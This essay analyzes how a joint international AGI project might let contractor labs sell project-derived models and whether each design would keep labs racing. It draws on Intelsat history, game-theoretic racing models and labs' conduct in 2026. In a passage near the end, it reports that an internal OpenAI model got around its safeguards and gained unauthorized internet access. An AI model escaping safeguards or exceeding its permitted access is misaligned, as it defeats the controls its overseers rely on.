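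The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964, and COMSAT managed it. COMSAT held competitions to choose the companies that would develop the technology. A member country's firms could expect contracts in proportion to the country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. Members also received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to all inventions and technical data.

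A contractor lab would be in the position of the satellite makers rather than COMSAT. If the same rule applied to a joint AI project, every member country could use the methods a lab developed for it, so the lab could keep little to itself. Forethought's history focuses on the members and doesn't cover what the satellite makers could sell to other customers.

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, largely because governments kept competitors out. The 1964 agreements ruled out regional systems, and from 1965 American policy barred the launch of other communications satellites from the United States. Governments gradually eased these restrictions. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and new agreements in 1973 set out a procedure for approving separate systems. Europe had a regional system by the early 1980s, and in 1984 President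 Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat. Fiber-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic in the 1990s, and its members privatized it in 2001. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, stayed small throughout.

The limit on large training runs would protect an AI project in the same way, as long as governments agreed to keep the limit. The terms for companies could change too. Under the 1973 agreements, COMSAT handed over the management of Intelsat by 1979. Forethought's draft treaty is also interim. Members would replace it within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, so a lab that had won the right to sell models derived from the project might have to negotiate for it again.

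### Five ways to handle sales

The proposals suggest five designs, though no author sets them out as a list.

| Design | Who sells the model | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No private sale | Nobody | Forethought's treaty, until members vote to deploy |
| Project sale | The project, which shares the profits | Forethought's treaty after that vote |
| Hosted access | Labs, without handing over the weights | Brundage's remote access, though he doesn't name the seller |
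| Delay or levy | Labs, later or for a charge | Profit-sharing in Cheng and Katzke's list, which they don't recommend |
| Free sale | Labs, on their own terms | Bostrom's corporations, without a joint project |

If nobody may sell the model, a lab still has its contract payments, its separate products and whatever its staff have learned. None of these authors favors a permanent ban on selling the model. Brundage wants commercial "spinoffs" before the project trains its most powerful models, so that the public sees some benefit and keeps supporting the project.

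If the project sells the models, a lab earns income but doesn't control the sales. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year after running costs, and the lab that built it owns 5 percent of the project. The lab receives $500 million a year but has no say over price or customers, because its shares carry no votes. Forethought favors this design, and Intelsat worked this way, selling satellite service itself and paying its members a return.

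With hosted access, a lab's customers send requests to the model and receive answers, while the weights stay in a secure data center. The lab could set prices, look after customers and build products around the model. If it also held the weights, it could retrain the model and use it for its own research. If the project held them, the lab would be more like SNECMA, which sold engines built around a core it couldn't open. The draft treaty is closer to the second arrangement. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, if that proves technically feasible, and two-thirds of those members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

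A delay or a levy would let a lab sell more freely but make the right to sell worth less. With a 10 percent levy on profits, the lab in the example would keep $9 billion a year and get back $50 million through its shares. With a one-year delay, the lab would miss the first year of sales and then sell a model that the project had probably surpassed. Brundage's idea of wider access to weaker versions of the best model would have a similar effect, because customers would always have a weaker model than the project.

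Under free sale, the lab can license the weights or adapt the model as it likes, and it keeps the whole $10 billion if it has no competitors. The draft treaty would allow this if members voted for it, although the lab would still need permission for its next large training run. Bostrom would let corporations sell freely under government regulation, but he takes no position on whether there should be one corporation or several. If there were several, a competitor might sell a harmful product that one company had held back.

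### Why would a lab agree to the stricter designs?

Bostrom suggests that AI companies may find contract work for a joint project less appealing than running their own AGI efforts. This is a serious objection to the first two designs, which give a lab little or nothing from sales. Forethought replies in part that the project would pay for much larger training runs than a company could manage alone. Under the treaty, a lab in a member country that turned down the contract also couldn't freely train large models by itself. That makes the contract more attractive, but governments would have to pass the restrictions over the objections of the companies they hoped to hire.

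Brundage gives companies other reasons to join. They might prefer a joint project to heavy regulation or nationalization, value the revenue and prestige, or think it the right thing to do. He would also let them commit gradually. One company might contribute 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. Companies could also sign agreements that take effect only when enough others have joined. These steps reduce the risk that a company gives up its advantage while its rivals keep theirs. But Brundage leaves open whether a company could sell the results, so it would have to decide how much to contribute without knowing that.

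## Would AI labs allowed to sell project-derived models keep racing?

The labs would certainly keep competing for customers. Whether they would also rush to build more powerful models, or cut safety work to do so, depends mainly on how much more the first lab to finish would earn than the rest and on whether labs could still train their own frontier models. If every contractor lab could sell the same model, the right to sell might make them more careful. No joint project of this kind exists yet, so these conclusions are inferences from economic models and from the labs' behavior in 2026.

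### Who would be racing whom?

If a project hired two or more labs, they could race each other, for instance to win the next contract. Hiring only one lab wouldn't entirely prevent racing, because teams within a single project can also race, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out.

The project as a whole could also race outside developers, such as a lab that refused to join or a company in a country that did not sign the treaty. Governments could race each other as well. Forethought argues that a longer American lead over China would let the United States hurry less, but that merging Western projects might prompt China to merge its own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may be against a state's own interest because it makes the state's opponents more likely to race.

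Sales rights would affect contractor labs most directly, because a customer who buys from one lab may stop buying from another. Outside developers would face more competing products, but the right to sell might also tempt them to join the project. Exports would matter most to governments, because foreign developers can learn from a model's answers. Sales might therefore shorten the project's lead over other countries, though this is an inference, and its importance depends on how much a developer can learn from answers alone.

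### How sales could keep the labs racing

The argument goes from revenue to spending, then to shared methods and rivals' reactions. The evidence is stronger for revenue and rivals' reactions than for spending and shared methods.

A lab with growing revenue attracts investors who expect it to keep growing. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit motives among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A lab that sold a project-derived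 model would presumably face the same pressure to keep improving it.

A lab could spend the money from selling these models on computing power and staff outside the project. This is an inference, and it depends on how tightly governments limit outside training. Forethought's draft treaty limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs, so a lab could do many runs just below the limit without asking permission. It could also hire researchers to find methods that get more out of each computing operation.

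Engineers would also carry methods from the project to their labs' own models, as IBM's engineers did after SAGE. This could make the labs' products more alike. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that decide when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. Firms in the model may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Applying this result to labs that share a project's methods is another inference.

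Rivals would then respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants in a game risk far less than a company does, but labs could plausibly behave the same way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

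The main weakness of this argument is that it applies almost as well to labs that can't sell the project's model. Those labs already sell their own models, so they have the revenue, the investors and the rivals. Banning sales of project-derived models would therefore reduce the pressure to race but not remove it.

### Why sales might not matter much

If governments stopped frontier training outside the project, a lab couldn't get ahead by rushing to train a better model. The labs would all sell versions of the project's model and compete on price, reliability and the software around it. Forethought describes an arrangement like this, in which many companies could adapt the project's models through further training and compete to sell access.

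Competition over products can still be dangerous, because a lab might release its version before testing it properly. Choi and colleagues model this behavior, but they also find an opposite effect, in which firms hold back so that rivals run into the problems first. The project could avoid the rush by requiring the same tests of every version and setting one release date for all the labs.

Sales rights might also reduce the number of separate racers by persuading more labs to join the project, much as the prospect of other customers encouraged SpaceX to put its own money into a rocket for NASA. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share that goes to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm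 than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

In the same model, more money for each firm always speeds up development. It can also improve safety when there are few firms, because each can afford to work on both, but it reduces safety when there are many. This suggests that sales revenue would do the least harm if most leading labs had joined the project.

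Competition can also make labs safer. Forethought notes that rivals scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while it sets this example, and that its racing encourages others to race too.

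### A model of two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple way to see which sales terms would matter. Each lab has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because careful work slows it down, and the lab with the highest score finishes first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every lab gets nothing.

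A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other lab, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call "enmity". If e is 0, a lab doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the labs know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can catch up only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to the follower, while staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower stays behind as long as:

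s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, capped at 1. It cuts corners on safety when the follower is close behind or when losing is much worse than winning.

Enmity needn't involve any hostility. For a lab that cares only about money, it can be calculated from the contract. This translation is an inference and isn't in the original paper. If a lab earns W when it finishes first and L when its rival does, then:

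e = (W − L) ÷ W

Suppose a project hires two labs, and each will earn $6 billion if either succeeds. The first to finish will also win follow-on work worth $2 billion. Selling the model would bring in another $8 billion. The leading lab is ahead by 0.2.

| Who may sell the model | Lab earns if first, $ billion | Lab earns if second, $ billion | e | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
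| Only the lab that finishes first | 16 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Both labs, with equal sales | 12 | 10 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

When only the winner may sell, the leader's safety falls to 0.32. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.12, which would give it a 12 percent chance of $16 billion, worth $1.92 billion on average. Staying behind gives it a 32 percent chance of $6 billion, which is also worth $1.92 billion, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by overtaking.

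When both labs may sell, they are safer than if neither could. Each has more to lose from a disaster, and only $2 billion of the winner's $12 billion income comes from finishing first. The safety levels mean little because they come from invented figures. The useful result is that the risk depends on the gap between first and second place as a share of the winner's income, and the right to sell can widen or narrow that gap.

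Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a similar conclusion about sharing. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If it gives away a share τ, and the firms regard the donation as d times as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by:

(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × d)

If the winner gives away half and d is 0.4, enmity falls by three-eighths. In the example where only the winner may sell, that would raise the leader's safety from 0.32 to 0.51. Sharing reduces enmity because the loser also values the donation, so if d is 1, meaning that the firms place no value on it, enmity doesn't change.

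Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two labs have an enmity of 0.625 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. If neither lab knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety of 0.4. If they know both, the winner's average safety is about 0.27, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind reduces its safety to stay ahead.

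### What if the labs can respond to each other?

In the Armstrong model, each lab chooses once and can't react. But a joint project would last for years, and each lab would see at least some of what the others did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. The firms are safe as long as their capabilities don't get ahead of safety research, which improves at a steady rate. The paper examines when the firms would keep to that safe pace without government intervention.

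Four quantities matter. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Safety research advances at a speed g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once capabilities pass the safe level, there is an annual hazard of disaster, λ, which this example treats as constant. The firms can't sustain the safe pace if:

λ < (1 − g) × (α − β)

They can always sustain it if:

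λ ≥ (1 − g) × α

Between these limits, the outcome depends on how long a firm can hide its progress. If one firm speeds up in secret, its rival responds only after finding out, and by then the first firm has a lasting lead.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5. A year of work at full speed then raises a firm's profit by 65 percent and cuts its rival's by 26 percent. The two limits are 0.10 and 0.25, and a hazard of 0.15 a year falls between them. With future profit discounted at 30 percent a year, the paper's formulas imply that the firms can keep to the safe pace if hidden progress comes to light within about 1.8 years. If sales rights raise α to 0.55, because a better model earns more, that time falls to about one year. Treating sales rights as a rise in α is an inference, but it shows how they could make a cautious agreement more fragile without making it impossible.

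Secrecy is harmful in this model but helpful in Armstrong's. Labs in Armstrong's model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close behind can only tempt them to cut corners. Here they can respond to each other, so a lab has less reason to speed up if it knows its rivals will soon notice. This model is closer to a project that lasts for years.

Labs may keep racing even if they can see what their rivals are doing. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), stopping is permanent, and each firm would like the other to stop first when news travels with a delay. If a firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a reckless company that never stops, both race until disaster. A joint project might increase trust because the labs would work under the same rules, but neither model includes a project that can enforce a safety standard. A government that tested every AI system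 before release could prevent the corner-cutting that both models allow.

### What did the labs do in 2026?

The labs depend far less on government money than IBM did in the early 1950s, when SAGE supplied most of its computing revenue. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Even if Anthropic had earned the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 0.3 percent of its annualized revenue. Other agencies also buy AI services, so the government's share is probably larger, but it would have to be many times larger to matter as much as SAGE did to IBM.

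A contract of that size gives a lab little reason to give up commercial sales. A joint project could offer much more money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and the joint project it proposes would fund even larger runs. A lab that received a large share of that funding would depend on the project much as IBM depended on SAGE. The project could then ask for stricter sales terms, though this too is an inference.

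Rivals clearly influenced the labs' plans. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard, Fudenberg and Koh recount. The next month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is good evidence that competition makes a company less willing to stop, although it concerns a policy and not an actual decision.

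In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Within nine hours on September 12, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

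OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The company said the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also asked for common industry standards so that firms would not be at a disadvantage for testing their systems longer.

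On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be about half of it. UA.News reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

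Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and it released two new models on November 9. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. But Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding one model back from February to June.

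These events support parts of both arguments. Labs with large commercial sales did slow down, so revenue doesn't force a lab to race constantly. Revenue may even make slowing down easier, since a company that has just raised $81.3 billion can get through a six-week pause. But the labs treated a few weeks as a serious sacrifice and asked for rules that would bind their rivals. They also slowed the training of future models more than the sale of existing ones, which is consistent with the idea that labs would protect their products first. The pauses lasted weeks or months, so they are weak evidence of whether a lab would accept a slower pace for years.

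They also had little effect on the race between states. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. A joint project limited to the United States and its allies would face the same problem, whatever its rules on sales.

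### Which of the five designs would leave a reason to race?

The table applies these arguments to the five designs, with hosted access split into two versions. The entries are inferences from the two-lab example and assume that the project employs more than one lab.

| Design | Reward for finishing first | Where competition would go |
|---|---|---|
| No private sale | Small, mainly the next contract | To labs' own models and labs that refuse to join |
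| Project sale | Small if labs' shares don't depend on who finishes first | To outside developers |
| Hosted access for the builder only | Large | Stays between contractor labs |
| Hosted access for all contractor labs | Small | To prices and products |
| Delay or levy | Large unless the levy is heavy or everyone starts selling together | Stays between contractor labs, usually in a weaker form |
| Free sale by the builder | Largest | Stays between contractor labs and extends to their next models |

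A ban on selling project-derived models would remove much of the reward for racing within the project, but it would mostly move the race to models that labs could still sell. The ban would therefore work only with a firm limit on training outside the project, and labs might accept both restrictions only in exchange for a very large contract.

If the project sold the model itself and paid each lab through its shares, finishing first would change a lab's income very little. In the example, if the two labs split $8 billion of sales income equally, the result would be the same as when both may sell. Both labs would then benefit from a model that worked safely. But they would have less reason to work hard, because a lab would earn nearly as much for poor work as for good work. The project could pay a bonus for quality, but a bonus for speed would bring the race back.

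The effect of hosted access depends heavily on who receives it. If only the lab that built the model may sell it, the reward for building it is nearly the same as under free sale, although the lab can't take the weights away. If every contractor lab may sell the same model from the same date, they compete mainly to sell it. Forethought warns that such arrangements would be a matter of policy, so a powerful project could abandon them more easily than companies could stop competing in an open market.

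A small levy does little to improve safety. In the example where only the winner may sell, a 10 percent levy on sales raises the leader's safety from 0.32 to 0.33, and a 50 percent levy raises it to 0.40. The effect of delaying sales depends on when the delay starts. If each lab must wait one year after finishing, the first to finish is still the first to sell, but if the project sets a single date for everyone, finishing early gives a lab no sales advantage.

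Labs would have the strongest reason to race if the lab that built a model could sell it freely, because it would keep the full reward and the weights. The limit on large training runs would be the main restraint, but only if members were willing to refuse permission.

Project sale and hosted access for all contractor labs are the designs that best reduce the reward for finishing first, but labs would still compete for the original contract. They would probably spend their own money trying to show that they had the most capable model, much as firms spend their own money to win the Pentagon's design competitions. Sales rights would make the contract more valuable, so a race could begin before the project did. Hiring all the qualified labs, or choosing them partly on their safety records, would weaken the incentive to race.

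### What would someone have to check?

Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was training a frontier model outside the project. Large training runs need large data centers, so they are easier to find than most kinds of research. Inspectors would also have to detect whether a lab had split one run into several smaller ones or found a method that made a permitted run as productive as a forbidden one. The treaty's test of whether a model can meaningfully automate AI research would be harder to apply than a count of operations.

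They would also need to see the labs' progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in a firm could do this, leaving it less time to speed up in secret. American labs have taken a small step in that direction. At a White House meeting on December 3, 2026, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But an auditor who checks safety controls might not see a lab's training schedule. To test a claim like Anthropic's six-week delay, someone outside the company would need both the original schedule and the new one.

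Income sharing would be easier to check, because accountants already audit contractors' costs and sales. But the Pentagon's experience with recoupment suggests that the project shouldn't rely only on the sellers' reports. If the project hosted the model itself, it could count each lab's use directly.

The knowledge staff bring from the project to a lab's own models is the hardest thing to check. Inspectors can search for copied code and compare training records, but they can't tell whether an engineer chose a method because of something learned on the project. Barring staff from similar commercial work for a year would be easier to enforce, but it would make hiring harder.
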